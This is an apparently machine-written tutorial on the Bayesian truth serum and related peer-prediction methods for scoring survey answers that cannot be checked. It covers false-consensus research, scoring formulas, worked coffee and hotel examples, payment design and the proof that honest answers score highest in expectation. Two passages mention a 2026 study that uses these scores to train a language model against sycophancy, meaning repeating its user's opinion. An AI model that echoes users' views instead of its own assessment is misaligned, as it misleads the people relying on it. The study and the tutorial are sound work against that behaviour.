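# Asking respondents to predict other people's answers as a way to detect uninformative feedback

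## Why answers that cannot be checked need a second question

Surveys, product ratings and data-labelling projects often depend on answers that nobody can check against the truth. Some methods therefore ask each respondent for their own answer and for a forecast of what share of the other respondents will give each answer. The survey's owner can check the forecast against the actual shares once all the replies are in. Researchers have used such forecasts to score respondents' own answers, to pay people for honesty, and to find respondents whose answers carry no information.

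Suppose a hotel emails each guest the next morning with a single yes-or-no question: did you sleep well? The manager will never find out whether a particular "yes" is true. Weaver and Prelec (2013) point out in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that someone who already knew the right answer for each person would not need a survey.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 methods, gives more serious examples of the same difficulty, such as volunteers who report their side effects in a drug trial, eyewitnesses to a crime, and experts who judge what a policy would have done had the government adopted it. Sometimes there is an outcome, but it cannot be used to check the answer. If a member of an admissions committee can veto an applicant, her "no" will always match the result. Where a trustworthy outcome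 will arrive in time, Lehmann advises scoring people against it directly, because honesty is then the best strategy whatever the other respondents do.

### Answers that carry no information

The guest's signal is what she privately knows, in this case how she slept. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, define an uninformative strategy as one that stays the same whatever the signal. Such a strategy can be random. For example, a guest who chooses her answers by flipping a coin follows the same strategy whether she slept well or badly.

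Suppose 100 guests reply. Eighty answer from experience, and 30% of those slept badly, which makes 24 answers of "no". The other 20 give uninformative answers. If they click at random, they add about ten more "no"s, and the manager sees about 34% "no". If they tap "yes" without thinking, just to dismiss the form, the manager sees 24%. TheQ figure is also 24% if they give some thought to what most guests will say and answer "yes" for that reason. From the answers alone, the manager can't tell which of these happened, or that anything went wrong.

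A woman who booked a hotel room for her father receives the feedback email in his place and may reply with a sincere guess. Her answer is honest, but it gives no information about his stay.

The daughter's problem is ignorance, which needs a different remedy from dishonesty. A guest who slept badly but writes "yes" to be kind to the night porter has a signal and withholds it. Payment might change her mind, but it can't give the daughter a memory of a room she never saw. Between the two is the guest who could recall the night properly but doesn't bother. Lehmann argues that if recalling takes any effort, and the reward is the same either way, a self-interested respondent won't do it. People are often more generous than that. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, cite a large sample of eBay sales from 1999 in which more than half of the transactions drew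 unpaid feedback.

Dishonest answers are also not necessarily uninformative. A guest who always writes the opposite of the truth is lying, but her answer depends entirely on her signal, and anyone who knew her habit could work out the signal by reversing the answer. Nor does an uninformative answer have to be a lie. Weaver and Prelec count carelessness, inattention and lack of introspection as departures from the truth, alongside deliberate deception. They also warn that a low score does not prove that a respondent lied, just as a wrong answer on a school test does not show that the student meant to get it wrong.

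### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious way to reward answers without an answer key is to reward people who agree. The best-known example is the ESP Game. The computer scientists von Ahn and Dabbish introduced it in 2004 to get pictures labelled cheaply. Two players who cannot communicate see the same picture and type words for it. Once both have typed the same word, they score points and move on to the next picture. Random pairing and a list of forbidden words make collusion harder. According to Waggoner and Chen, the game has produced labels for over a hundred million images, so rewarding agreement, or "output agreement", clearly does get people to provide answers.

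Rewarding players for matching a partner's answer encourages obvious answers. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx. If she doubts that her partner can tell one lynx from another, she does better to type "lynx" and keep the more specific answer to herself. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) support the same point in *Rethinking the ESP Game* with a program that plays without using the picture. It predicts the likely next label from the labels already there.

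Waggoner and Chen proved more generally that paying players for agreement can draw out their common knowledge, meaning what they all know, know that the others know, and so on without end, but gives them no reason to report anything more. Common knowledge may be enough for naming everyday objects, which explains the game's success, but the hotel manager wants to learn what guests know privately.

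A worked example by Miller and colleagues, about a product of high or low quality, fits the hotel. Suppose a hotel is either quiet or noisy and guests think the two equally likely before they arrive. That starting belief is their prior. In a quiet hotel 85% of guests sleep well, in a noisy one 45%, so the overall chance of a good night is 65%. Now a guest sleeps badly. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, and the revised belief is her posterior:

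- The chance that the hotel is quiet falls from 0.5 to (0.15 × 0.5) / 0.35, or about 0.214.
- The chance that another guest slept well is therefore 0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45, or about 0.54.

For a guest who slept well, the same sum comes to 0.71.

The hotel could pay one euro to any guest whose answer matches that of another guest picked at random. If the others answer honestly, a guest who slept badly expects to earn 46 cents by writing "no" and 54 cents by writing "yes", so she writes "yes". A guest who slept well also writes "yes", and the manager has paid for identical answers. The damage is greatest where there is already a good reputation. Miller and colleagues describe an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is spotless. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement gives her a reason to hide what happened.

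### What the forecasts add

The guest who slept badly thinks 46% of the others did too, while the guest who slept well thinks only 29% of the others slept badly. Their estimates differ exactly as their signals do. Both expect "yes" to be the majority answer, so rewarding them for naming the majority answer would not reveal the difference. Asking each guest what percentage of the others will say "yes" would.

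People who hold a view generally expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it expect, though they may still think it uncommon. Psychologists had evidence of this long before anyone built a scoring method on it.

In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. The board read "Repent" for 40 of them. Half agreed and half refused, and all then estimated how many other students would agree. Those who had agreed estimated 63.5% on average, while those who had refused estimated 23.3%. The gap was smaller for another 40 students, whose board read "Eat at Joe's". Those who agreed estimated 60.8%, and those who refused estimated 43.3%.

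An earlier questionnaire in the same paper shows more clearly why the claim has to be relative. Students imagined receiving a speeding ticket with errors in it and chose between paying the fine and contesting it in court. Those who would contest it thought 48.3% of their peers would do the same, while those who would pay thought only 28.2% would contest. The contesters saw themselves as a minority, but still gave a higher estimate of how many would contest than the payers did.

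The strength of the effect varied by question. Across 34 questions about the students' own traits, habits and expectations, the estimates differed in the predicted direction on 32, but only 11 of the differences were significant at the 1% level. Questions about routine activities, such as watching television or playing tennis every week, produced no significant difference. It is probably unwise to assume the effect holds for a question without data on it.

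Ross and colleagues called the pattern a "false" consensus because they took it for a bias in which people project themselves onto others. Robyn Dawes, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had disputed this since 1989 and restated his case in Dawes (1999), *A message from psychologists to economists*. Suppose two people each draw one chip from a bag holding an unknown mix of blue and red, and one draws blue and the other red. Their best estimates of the mix should differ. If one chip should not change an estimate, then neither should the next, and by the same reasoning neither should a sample of 100,000. A person's own choice is likewise one draw from an unknown mix of choices, and Dawes saw no reason why it should be less informative than the previous student's choice.

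A bias may not be needed to explain the size of the gap. Someone who initially thinks every mix of blue and red chips is equally likely should estimate the blue share at two-thirds after drawing a blue chip and one-third after drawing a red one, a difference of 33 points. The students' estimates differed by 29 points across both sandwich boards, and by 40 for "Repent" alone. The comparison is loose because nobody knows what the students believed beforehand. Dawes also had evidence on accuracy from a 1996 study with Mulford, in which Oregon students predicted how most Berkeley students had answered yes/no items on a personality test. They were quite accurate when they predicted their own answer, but had no accuracy when they predicted the opposite.

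Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, accepted Dawes's principle but denied that it describes what people do. They had 122 students at Brown University agree or disagree with 40 statements and then estimate how many people in the general population would agree. For every statement, the students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. But students also tended to overshoot the true figure more on statements they endorsed, which proper updating would not produce, though the average correlation was small (0.16). Neither warning the students about the bias nor showing them the correct figure after every estimate removed it. Weaver and Prelec cite a contrary result from Engelmann and Strobel (2000), who showed participants the actual choices of some of their peers. Those participants gave their own choice no special weight, and often gave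 it too little.

Researchers dispute whether people rely too heavily on their own answer when predicting other people's, but the link between the two is well established. Krueger and Clement count more than a hundred studies since 1931 that found it. For a scoring method, the link matters more than its cause. Weaver and Prelec say it is essential that people on each side of a question predict more support for their own answer than the other side does, and that both sides expect this difference. The dispute still matters somewhat, because an exact proof that respondents score best by answering honestly requires them to update correctly.

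### Two ways to turn forecasts into rewards

Paying for forecasts takes care because some payment rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and her pay is the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. Stating 70% earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, but stating 100% earns 0.70, so she exaggerates. A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating her true belief is the only way to get the highest expected score. The logarithmic rule, which scores her by the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, is strictly proper. Under it, stating 70% has an expected score of −0.61, compared with −0.76 for 90% and −0.69 for 50%. These scores are negative, but adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the incentive.

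When people's rewards depend on one another's answers, each person's best answer depends on what the others do. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, nobody expects to gain by changing only their own strategy, given their beliefs and everyone else's strategies. It is called "Bayesian" because each person knows only her own signal and has to average over what the others may have seen. Under the hotel's one-euro scheme, honesty by everyone is not an equilibrium, because the guest who slept badly gains eight cents by switching to "yes". Everyone answering "yes" is an equilibrium, because a guest who answered differently would match nobody. Even when honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, it guarantees each person a reason to be honest only if she expects the others to be honest.

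Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser achieved such an equilibrium with a single question, in a method they sketched in a 2002 working paper and published in 2005. Under their peer-prediction method, the guest reports only "yes" or "no". The hotel then calculates how likely a guest with that signal should think another guest is to say "yes", which is 71% after a good night and 54% after a bad one. It scores this forecast against another guest's report using a strictly proper rule. With the logarithmic rule, a guest who slept badly expects −0.69 if she admits it and −0.75 if she writes "yes". She no longer has to match anyone's answer. As long as different signals lead to different forecasts, she does best by telling the truth, because the hotel then makes the right forecast for her.

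However, the hotel has to know the prior and the 85% and 45% figures in advance. A chain might estimate them from years of past ratings, but a researcher asking a new question has no data to estimate them from.

Dražen Prelec, a professor of management at MIT, removed the need for the survey's owner to know the respondents' shared prior by asking respondents to predict each other's answers. In Prelec (2004), *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, an answer scores well when it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted. The guest who slept badly can expect "no" to be a minority answer but still more common than predicted, because she knows that guests who slept well will underestimate how many people give it. Prelec proved that under his assumptions truthful answers earn the highest expected score, even for people who believe they are in the minority. The method still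 requires respondents to share a prior.

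## Asking the two questions and computing the scores

To use Prelec's method, a researcher needs a question with a fixed list of answers, a second question about how other people will answer the first, and a spreadsheet. The list has to be fixed because the scores depend on the share of respondents who give each answer. In *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, Prelec (2019) also assumes that each possible signal corresponds to exactly one answer. One of his sample questions asks for the best estimate of the temperature change by 2100 and offers four ranges, from below 2°C to above 8°C, so every estimate fits somewhere. If a canteen asks customers whether they prefer its new coffee or the old one, a customer who can't tell them apart has no honest answer. That customer could honestly answer "no" if the question were "Do you prefer the new coffee, yes or no?"

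### Wording the questions

A short list of possible answers makes forecasting easier. Respondents need to predict only one percentage for a yes/no question, but five percentages that add up to 100 for a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with five points. For this reason, Weaver and Prelec turned a seven-point familiarity scale into a yes/no question. Neville and Williams (2025) kept a five-point scale in *Does Truth Pay?*, but their online form showed respondents whether their percentages added up to 100.

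Respondents should forecast the answers people will give, because the researcher will compare the forecasts with those answers. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) had participants flip a coin five times in private and report the results. They then asked what proportion of all flips participants would report as heads. If they had asked what proportion would land heads, everyone could have said 50%, and the forecasts would have been useless. Weaver and Prelec worded their question less carefully in a survey that mixed real brands and names with invented ones. They asked what percentage of other people "will recognize" each item. Taken literally, the answer for an invented item is close to zero, even though many people claim to recognise invented items.

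The question should also specify whose answers respondents are to predict. Radas and Prelec (2019), in *Whose data can we trust*, asked online participants "will you buy" a product and what percentage of "your peers" would buy it. A participant could take "peers" to mean friends, people of the same age or the other participants, but only the other participants' answers are available for comparison. Frank and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking about all participants in the experiment. Prelec describes an American election survey that asked for forecasts about the respondent's state and also about her social circle, defined as adults she knew in the state and had communicated with in the past month. Forecasts about social circles may help predict an election, but they are a poor fit for the scores below because each respondent has a different circle, so the forecasts can't all be checked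 against the same set of shares.

Respondents should answer privately, because someone who has seen the tally can copy it instead of consulting her own experience. Keeping answers private from the researcher is harder, because the payment depends on them. Weaver and Prelec concede that for stigmatised behaviour, guaranteeing anonymity may encourage honesty more than paying respondents does.

### The formulas

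For each answer, let *a* be its actual share, *f* one respondent's forecast of that share, and *g* the geometric mean of all respondents' forecasts. The formulas are then:

Information score = ln(*a* / *g*), for the answer the respondent gave

Prediction score = the sum, over every answer on the list, of *a* × ln(*f* / *a*)

Total score = information score + α × prediction score

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The information score is positive when an answer is more common than the forecasts implied and negative when it is less common. The logarithm makes the scores symmetric, so an answer twice as common as forecast scores +0.69 and an answer half as common scores −0.69. Everyone who gives the same answer to a question gets the same information score for it.

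The prediction score is zero when the forecast matches the actual shares exactly and negative otherwise. It is the forecast's average score under the logarithmic rule from the rain example, taken over all respondents' answers, minus the average a perfect forecast would get. Radas and Prelec describe it as a measure of relative entropy, the standard measure in information theory of how much one distribution differs from another.

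The weight α can be any positive number. Frank and colleagues set it to 1. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) also sets it to 1 and uses the scores to train a language model.

The geometric mean of 100 forecasts is the hundredth root of their product. It gives more weight to low forecasts than an ordinary average does. For example, the ordinary average of 90% and 10% is 50%, while their geometric mean is 30%. In a spreadsheet, it is easier to get the same result by averaging the natural logarithms of the forecasts and then applying the exponential function.

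A forecast of 0% breaks both formulas, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If even one respondent forecasts 0% for an answer, the geometric mean of the forecasts for that answer is zero, and everyone who gave that answer gets an infinite information score. Radas and Prelec replace 0% with 0.1% and 100% with 99.9% before computing the scores. If there are more than two answers, the researcher should also scale the forecasts so that they add up to 100%.

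### A worked example

Suppose the new coffee is either a hit, which 80% of customers would prefer to the old one, or a flop, which only 40% would prefer. The customers know these figures and, before they taste the coffee, think a hit and a flop are equally likely.

A customer who likes the new coffee raises her estimate of the chance of a hit to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.667. She then forecasts a "yes" share of 0.667 × 0.8 + 0.333 × 0.4, or about 67%. A customer who doesn't like it lowers his estimate to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.25 and forecasts a "yes" share of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 50%.

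The coffee turns out to be a hit. Of 100 customers, 80 say "yes" and 20 say "no", all honestly. The geometric means of their forecasts are:

- For "yes", 0.8 × ln 0.667 + 0.2 × ln 0.5 = −0.463, and the exponential of −0.463 is 0.629, or 62.9%.
- For "no", 0.8 × ln 0.333 + 0.2 × ln 0.5 = −1.018, and the exponential of −1.018 is 0.361, or 36.1%.

The two figures add up to 99%, which is not an error, since geometric means need not add up to 100%. "Yes" was more common than forecast and "no" less common, so the information scores are:

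- "Yes": ln(0.8 / 0.629) = +0.24
- "No": ln(0.2 / 0.361) = −0.59

Everyone's forecast of "yes" was too low, but the yes-sayers came closer, and their prediction scores are higher:

- Yes-sayers: 0.8 × ln(0.667 / 0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.333 / 0.2) = −0.146 + 0.102 = −0.04
- No-sayers: 0.8 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) = −0.376 + 0.183 = −0.19

With α = 1, each yes-sayer has a total score of +0.196 and each no-sayer has −0.785. The lower half of this table shows the results of the same calculation for a flop, where 40 customers say "yes" and 60 say "no".

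| State and answer | Respondents | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, "yes" | 80 | +0.24 | −0.04 | +0.20 |
| Hit, "no" | 20 | −0.59 | −0.19 | −0.78 |
| Flop, "yes" | 40 | −0.34 | −0.15 | −0.49 |
| Flop, "no" | 60 | +0.34 | −0.02 | +0.32 |

The 20 customers who said "no" to the hit reported their taste honestly and made the best forecast they could from it, but each scored −0.78. Had the coffee been a flop, the same conduct would have earned +0.32. A customer who had clicked "yes" without tasting anything would have received the same +0.24 as the others who said "yes". A single score is therefore no evidence of whether an answer was good or bad, because honesty raises a customer's score only on average over the states that might have occurred.

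The scores of all 100 customers sum to zero. For the hit, the 80 customers who said yes gain a total of 80 × 0.196 = 15.7, and the 20 who said no lose a total of 20 × 0.785 = 15.7. The scores always cancel in this way because the average of the logarithms of everyone's forecasts is, by definition, the logarithm of *g*. The prediction scores of *n* respondents therefore sum to *n* times the sum of *a* × ln(*g* / *a*). The information scores sum to *n* times the sum of *a* × ln(*a* / *g*), which is the same quantity with the opposite sign. Here the information scores add up to +7.35 and the prediction scores to −7.35.

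Mytsyk and colleagues note that the scores sum to zero for any set of reports, honest or not. If α is 1 and both averages include the respondent being scored, a nonzero sum therefore indicates an error in the spreadsheet. The average score can't be used to judge whether a whole survey went well, because it is zero even if everyone answered at random.

### Rounded and extreme forecasts

Researchers have used both coarse and fine forecast scales. Weaver and Prelec offered 11 options in steps of ten percentage points, while Mytsyk and colleagues asked their model for a whole number from 0 to 100. Rounding changes the scores somewhat. If the yes-sayers in the coffee survey had to round 67% up to 70%, the information scores for the hit would be +0.20 and −0.51 instead of +0.24 and −0.59. The answers would still rank in the same order, but they might not if the actual and forecast shares were only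 a few points apart.

The treatment of extreme forecasts can matter more. Suppose ten of the 80 respondents who said "yes" carelessly forecast that 100% of customers would say "yes". Radas and Prelec's rule changes their forecasts for "no" from 0% to 0.1%. These ten forecasts, from a tenth of all respondents, lower the geometric mean for "no" enough to raise its information score from −0.59 to −0.01, which removes almost the entire penalty for "no".

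A higher minimum distorts the scores less. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, required a forecast of at least 1% for every answer. With that minimum, the information score for "no" would have risen only to −0.24. A higher minimum also reduces the penalty for the careless forecasters. A forecast of 99.9% for the hit has a prediction score of −0.88, compared with −0.43 for 99%. No minimum is inherently correct, so it seems wise to choose one before seeing the data and check whether the conclusions change under another. Enforcing the minimum in the form, as Schoenegger and Verheyen did, also lets respondents know which forecasts they are making.

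### The order of the questions

Most researchers ask for the forecast straight after the answer. Neville and Williams paired each question with its forecast and presented the pairs in random order. Thinking about other people may then change a respondent's own answers, at least from the second question onwards.

Schoenegger and Verheyen looked for such an effect among British participants who rated their agreement with seven statements on topics such as torture, free will and the nature of truth. One group of 173 made a forecast on the same page as each answer. Another group of 178 made all its forecasts after answering all seven. Neither group could earn a bonus. In an unplanned comparison, the two groups' answers differed significantly on one of the seven statements. That difference is doubtful, because the test treated one group's answers as an exact benchmark. Tests that allowed for chance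 variation in both groups found no significant differences.

The evidence for an effect is therefore weak, but the risk is easy to avoid. If respondents make their forecasts on a later page and can't go back, the forecasts can't influence the answers. The form then has to repeat each question, since few people will remember the exact wording.

Forecasting also takes time, particularly with long lists of answers. Weaver and Prelec suggest that, in theory, a researcher could ask a few randomly chosen respondents for forecasts and use those forecasts to score everyone else's answers. The others would fill in an ordinary survey, but they would have no prediction scores, so the totals would no longer sum to zero.

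### Scoring people as they arrive

The formulas require everyone's replies, so the researcher can't compute exact scores until the survey closes. To give immediate feedback, the researcher can score each respondent against earlier respondents. In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec started each group with replies from ten unpaid volunteers and recalculated the scores as participants arrived. On average, the gap between the scores for "recognise" and "do not recognise" kept the same sign from the first ten replies onwards, for real items and for invented ones.

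Those were averages over many items, and ten replies are too few to score a single question reliably. Even if the coffee is a hit, there is about a 12% chance that no more than six of the first ten customers say "yes". With exactly six, the information scores are +0.01 for "yes" and +0.02 for "no", so the next customer has almost nothing to gain or lose. There is also an 11% chance that all ten say "yes". The actual share of "no" is then zero, and the next customer to answer "no" scores minus infinity unless the researcher includes that customer's own reply in the count or sets a minimum for actual shares too.

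The timing of the feedback also matters. Weaver and Prelec showed participants what each answer paid only after they had chosen. Frank and colleagues showed some participants the current scores beside the options before they chose, which lets a respondent pick the best-paid answer without consulting her signal.

### Turning scores into payments

Since the scores sum to zero, some respondents must score below zero, and few people would join a survey if they might owe money. One solution is to pay respondents a rate per point plus a base payment. As with the rain forecasts, neither the rate nor the base payment changes which answer has the highest expected payment.

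The base payment must be large enough to cover the worst possible score. With 100 respondents, two answers, α = 1 and forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, that score is about −11.4 per question. Only a lone dissenter whose answer everyone had forecast at 99.9% would score that low. At ten cents a point, a survey of 20 questions would need a base payment of $22.80 to cover this case, which will almost certainly never arise.

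In two experiments, Weaver and Prelec paid participants $1.50 per point of information score. At that rate, "yes" in the coffee survey would earn 36 cents and "no" would cost 89 cents. In one of the experiments they used a cheaper guarantee, telling participants that they might lose money on individual items but that their total earnings would not be negative. The guarantee slightly weakens the incentive, because a participant whose total has fallen below zero has little to lose by answering carelessly from then on.

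The commonest arrangement is base pay plus a fixed bonus for the highest scorers, with scores summed over all questions:

| Survey | Base pay | Bonus | Who received the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues, coin flips | $0.05 | $0.50 | Top third |
| Schoenegger and Verheyen | £1.15 | £1 | Top third |
| Neville and Williams | £0.50 for each of two parts | £0.50 for each part | Top half |

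With a bonus of this kind, no payment is negative and the researcher knows the total cost in advance. But the bonus rewards rank, whereas Prelec's proof concerns the expected score. An answer that usually scores slightly above the others but occasionally scores far below them can have a low expected score and still give a respondent a good chance of finishing in the top third. Ties are also a problem. In the coffee survey, 80 people would tie for first place, with only about 33 bonuses to share. Summing scores over many questions makes ties rarer.

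The bonus has to outweigh whatever respondents could gain by lying. In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec paid some participants ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise and also offered $25 to the top third of scorers. Participants who claimed all 72 items would have earned $4.17 more from the ten-cent payments than the group actually did. A one-in-three chance of $25 is worth $8.33 on average, so Weaver and Prelec considered honesty the better bet. This comparison somewhat favours their scheme, because it assumes that an honest participant has a one-in-three chance of the bonus and a liar has none.

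Weaver and Prelec based these payments on the information score alone. Under this rule, respondents earn nothing directly for their forecasts and can even profit from false ones. If a respondent who answered "yes" in the coffee survey forecast 1% for "yes" instead of 67%, she would lower the geometric mean of the forecasts and raise her information score from 0.24 to 0.28. In a group of ten, the gain would be ten times as large. Including the prediction score removes this incentive, because the false forecast would lower her prediction score from −0.04 to −3.19.

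The scores can determine the size of a donation made on each respondent's behalf, instead of a payment to the respondent. Prelec quotes the instructions from a 2012 survey that did this, in which he, Leslie John and George Loewenstein asked researchers about their own questionable practices. Donating the money makes it easier to keep the survey anonymous, because respondents don't have to be identified in order to be paid.

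Respondents should understand when they will be paid, even if they don't learn how the scores work. Neville and Williams asked participants what share of them would receive a bonus. When all bonuses came at the end of the study, 96% answered correctly, but only 76% did when half the bonus money came midway through.

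## Why an honest answer earns the most in expectation

Weaver and Prelec explain the incentive with the question "Have you ever exaggerated the deductions on your income tax return?" They call people whose true answer is yes "rule benders" and everyone else "sticklers". Rule benders think rule bending is more common than sticklers think it is, and both groups know this.

Suppose rule benders forecast that 60% of respondents will say "yes", while sticklers forecast 35%. A rule bender trusts her own figure, so she expects 60% of respondents to forecast 60% and the other 40% to forecast 35%. The average forecast would then be 50%, ten points below the share she expects to say "yes". A stickler expects 65% of respondents to say "no" and, by the same calculation, an average forecast for "no" of about 56%, which is about nine points lower.

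The intuition is incomplete. With a longer list of answers, a respondent may expect several of them to be more common than forecast, and nothing so far shows that her own would score highest. The score also uses logarithms, and the average of a logarithm isn't the logarithm of the average. Mytsyk and colleagues published a full proof in August 2026, crediting the main argument to Prelec.

### The best forecast

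The proof concerns one respondent in a very large group whose other members all answer and forecast honestly. She doesn't know what share of the population has each signal. Each possible set of shares is a state, and the new coffee has two states, a hit and a flop. Everyone has the same prior over the states. Within a state, each person's signal is an independent draw, and every answer has a share above zero.

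Her forecast affects the prediction score only through the sum of *a* × ln *f* over all the answers. She doesn't know the actual shares *a*, but she can replace each with the share she expects, *p*. By Gibbs' inequality, a standard result about logarithms, the sum of *p* × ln *f* is highest only when *f* equals *p* for every answer, so her best forecast is what she actually believes.

This step assumes that the others answer honestly, because otherwise the shares of answers would differ from the shares of signals. It also assumes that the group is large, because in a small group her own answer would noticeably change the shares. In a large group, the same forecast is best whatever answer she gives, so answering dishonestly does not raise her prediction score.

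For example, a customer who likes the new coffee expects a prediction score of −0.08 if she forecasts 67% "yes". She thinks a hit is more likely than a flop, but if she forecasts the 80% "yes" that a hit would bring, her expected score drops to −0.13.

### The best answer

The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so the information score for an answer is the average of ln(*a* / *f*) over all respondents, where *f* is each respondent's forecast for that answer.

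Bayes' rule gives this ratio a meaning. Take a customer who dislikes the coffee. He gives a hit a 25% chance and forecasts 50% "yes". If he learned that one other customer liked it, his chance of a hit would rise to 0.25 × 0.8 / 0.5, or 40%, which is 1.6 times what it was. If the coffee is a hit, the actual share of "yes" is 80%, which is also 1.6 times his forecast. The two ratios are always equal:

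new probability of the state / old probability of the state = answer's share in that state / forecast share

The information score for "yes" is thus the logarithm of the factor by which one more honest "yes" would raise a person's belief in the true state, averaged over everybody. The common prior and the independent draws ensure that everyone would revise their beliefs in the way the respondent expects.

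When she is compared with one other person, his old probability doesn't depend on her answer, so she wants the expected logarithm of his new probability for the true state to be as high as possible. She is in effect choosing a forecast of the state and being scored on it by the logarithmic rule. That rule is strictly proper, so her best forecast is the belief she would hold if she knew both signals. Reporting her true signal gives him that belief.

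Suppose she likes the coffee and he doesn't. Anyone who knew both signals would put the chance of a hit at 40%. Answering "yes" corresponds to moving his forecast from 25% to 40%, and answering "no" corresponds to moving it to 10%. At a 40% chance of a hit, the first move is worth +0.05 on average and the second −0.26. She doesn't know whether he likes the coffee, but honesty is best whichever signal he has, so it is also best on average.

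Stochastic relevance, the condition that different signals lead to different beliefs about the state, makes honesty strictly better than lying. If two signals led to the same beliefs, a respondent could report one in place of the other without lowering her expected score. She must also want the highest expected score and have no other stake in what she says.

### Expected scores for the new coffee

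A customer who likes the coffee gives a hit a two-thirds chance. "Yes" scores +0.24 in a hit and −0.34 in a flop, so she expects 0.667 × 0.24 − 0.333 × 0.34, or about +0.05. The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Customer's taste | Chance given to a hit | Expected information score for "yes" | Expected information score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the new coffee | 67% | +0.05 | −0.28 |
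| Doesn't like it | 25% | −0.19 | +0.11 |

At the $1.50 per point that Weaver and Prelec paid, a lie would cost the first customer 49 cents on average and the second 46 cents. Weaver and Prelec's comparison with a school test applies here too. Two students who disagree on a question can't both be right, but each does best by giving the answer she believes.

An honest answer can have the highest expected score even when that score is zero or negative. With the prediction score included, an honest customer who likes the coffee expects a total of −0.031, and one who doesn't like it expects +0.047. Each customer has a 60% chance of liking the coffee, so the expected total before tasting is zero.

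A respondent may lose very little by lying. Suppose customers already know that either 62% or 58% of them will prefer the new coffee. One person's taste is then very weak evidence of which percentage is correct, and a customer who likes the coffee would lose only about half a cent by denying it. As Mytsyk and colleagues note, Prelec identified this weakness in 2004, along with a similar one that arises when people give the same answer for different reasons.

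These expectations are also accurate only if the customers' beliefs are. If three-quarters of new coffees were hits but customers still believed that half were, someone who disliked the coffee would average −0.12 for admitting it and −0.05 for lying. She would still expect to earn more by being honest, but a customer who learned from many such surveys might not.

### An equilibrium, not a dominant strategy

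According to the theorem, honesty by everyone is a strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that if all the others are honest, a respondent can get the highest expected score only by being honest too. This is a much weaker property than honesty being a dominant strategy, which would be best whatever the others did.

Honesty isn't a dominant strategy here. Suppose all the other customers reversed their answers and adjusted their forecasts to match. "No" would then mean what "yes" meant before, and a customer who liked the coffee would expect +0.05 for "no" and −0.28 for "yes". Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues show in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (2019) that honesty and relabellings of this kind are the only strict equilibria of BTS, though it also has weaker ones.

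No payment based only on what people report can make honesty dominant. Suppose the other customers have fixed their reports before tasting the coffee. An honest report from someone who likes the coffee then earns one fixed amount, and an honest report from someone who dislikes it earns another. If the amounts differ, the person whose honest report earns less would do better by lying. Honesty is safe for both only if the two amounts are equal for every set of reports the others might send, but then nobody gains anything by being honest.

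The same argument applies to the peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues. Waggoner and Chen make a stronger claim, that no method can guarantee even a strict honest equilibrium unless the designer knows how the respondents' information is structured or restricts the kinds of information they may have. Prelec's proof could perhaps use weaker assumptions, but some are unavoidable. Cvitanić and colleagues mention a method by Liu and Chen that achieves what its inventors call "uniform dominant" truthfulness, but it requires a noisy signal of the truth and enough respondents and tasks.

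The others don't all have to be honest, however. Mytsyk and colleagues study a group in which each member, with some fixed probability, ignores her signal and gives one particular answer. Their example is a language model that repeats its user's opinion, but the same mathematics applies to customers. As long as everyone's forecasts allow for these answers, an honest answer still earns more on average in a large group. Suppose a fifth of the coffee customers say "yes" regardless of taste. Someone who dislikes the coffee still expects +0.11 for saying so, while a false "yes" has an expected score of −0.12 instead of −0.19.

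### When the score has to be logarithmic

When everyone in a large group is honest, a respondent's total score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true state, minus the average of that logarithm over all respondents. If the coffee is a hit, the customers who liked it had given that state a probability of 66.7%, whose logarithm is −0.405. Those who didn't like it had given it 25%, whose logarithm is −1.386. With 80 customers who liked it and 20 who didn't, the average is −0.602. Subtracting this average gives scores of +0.196 and −0.785, the same totals as the original formulas. BTS therefore ranks respondents by the probability they gave to the true state, even though they never report that probability.

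Cvitanić and colleagues asked whether a different score could achieve the same result. They considered methods that make honesty a strict equilibrium for every possible prior, so the survey's owner need not know the prior. They also required "posterior locality", which means that a respondent's equilibrium score may depend on how common each signal is and on the probabilities that she and the others gave to the true state, but not on how anyone divided the remaining probability among the other states.

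For a single forecaster, the logarithm has long been known to be the only scoring rule that meets these requirements. Suppose she states a probability *q* for each state and receives *F*(*q*), where *q* is the probability she gave to the state that occurs. If her true probabilities are *p*, she maximises the sum of *p* × *F*(*q*) over all states, subject to the *q*s adding up to one. At the maximum, *p* × *F*′(*q*) must equal the same number, λ, for every state. For honesty to be best, this must hold when *q* equals *p*, so *F*′(*p*) = λ / *p*. The only functions with that slope are λ × ln *p* plus a constant.

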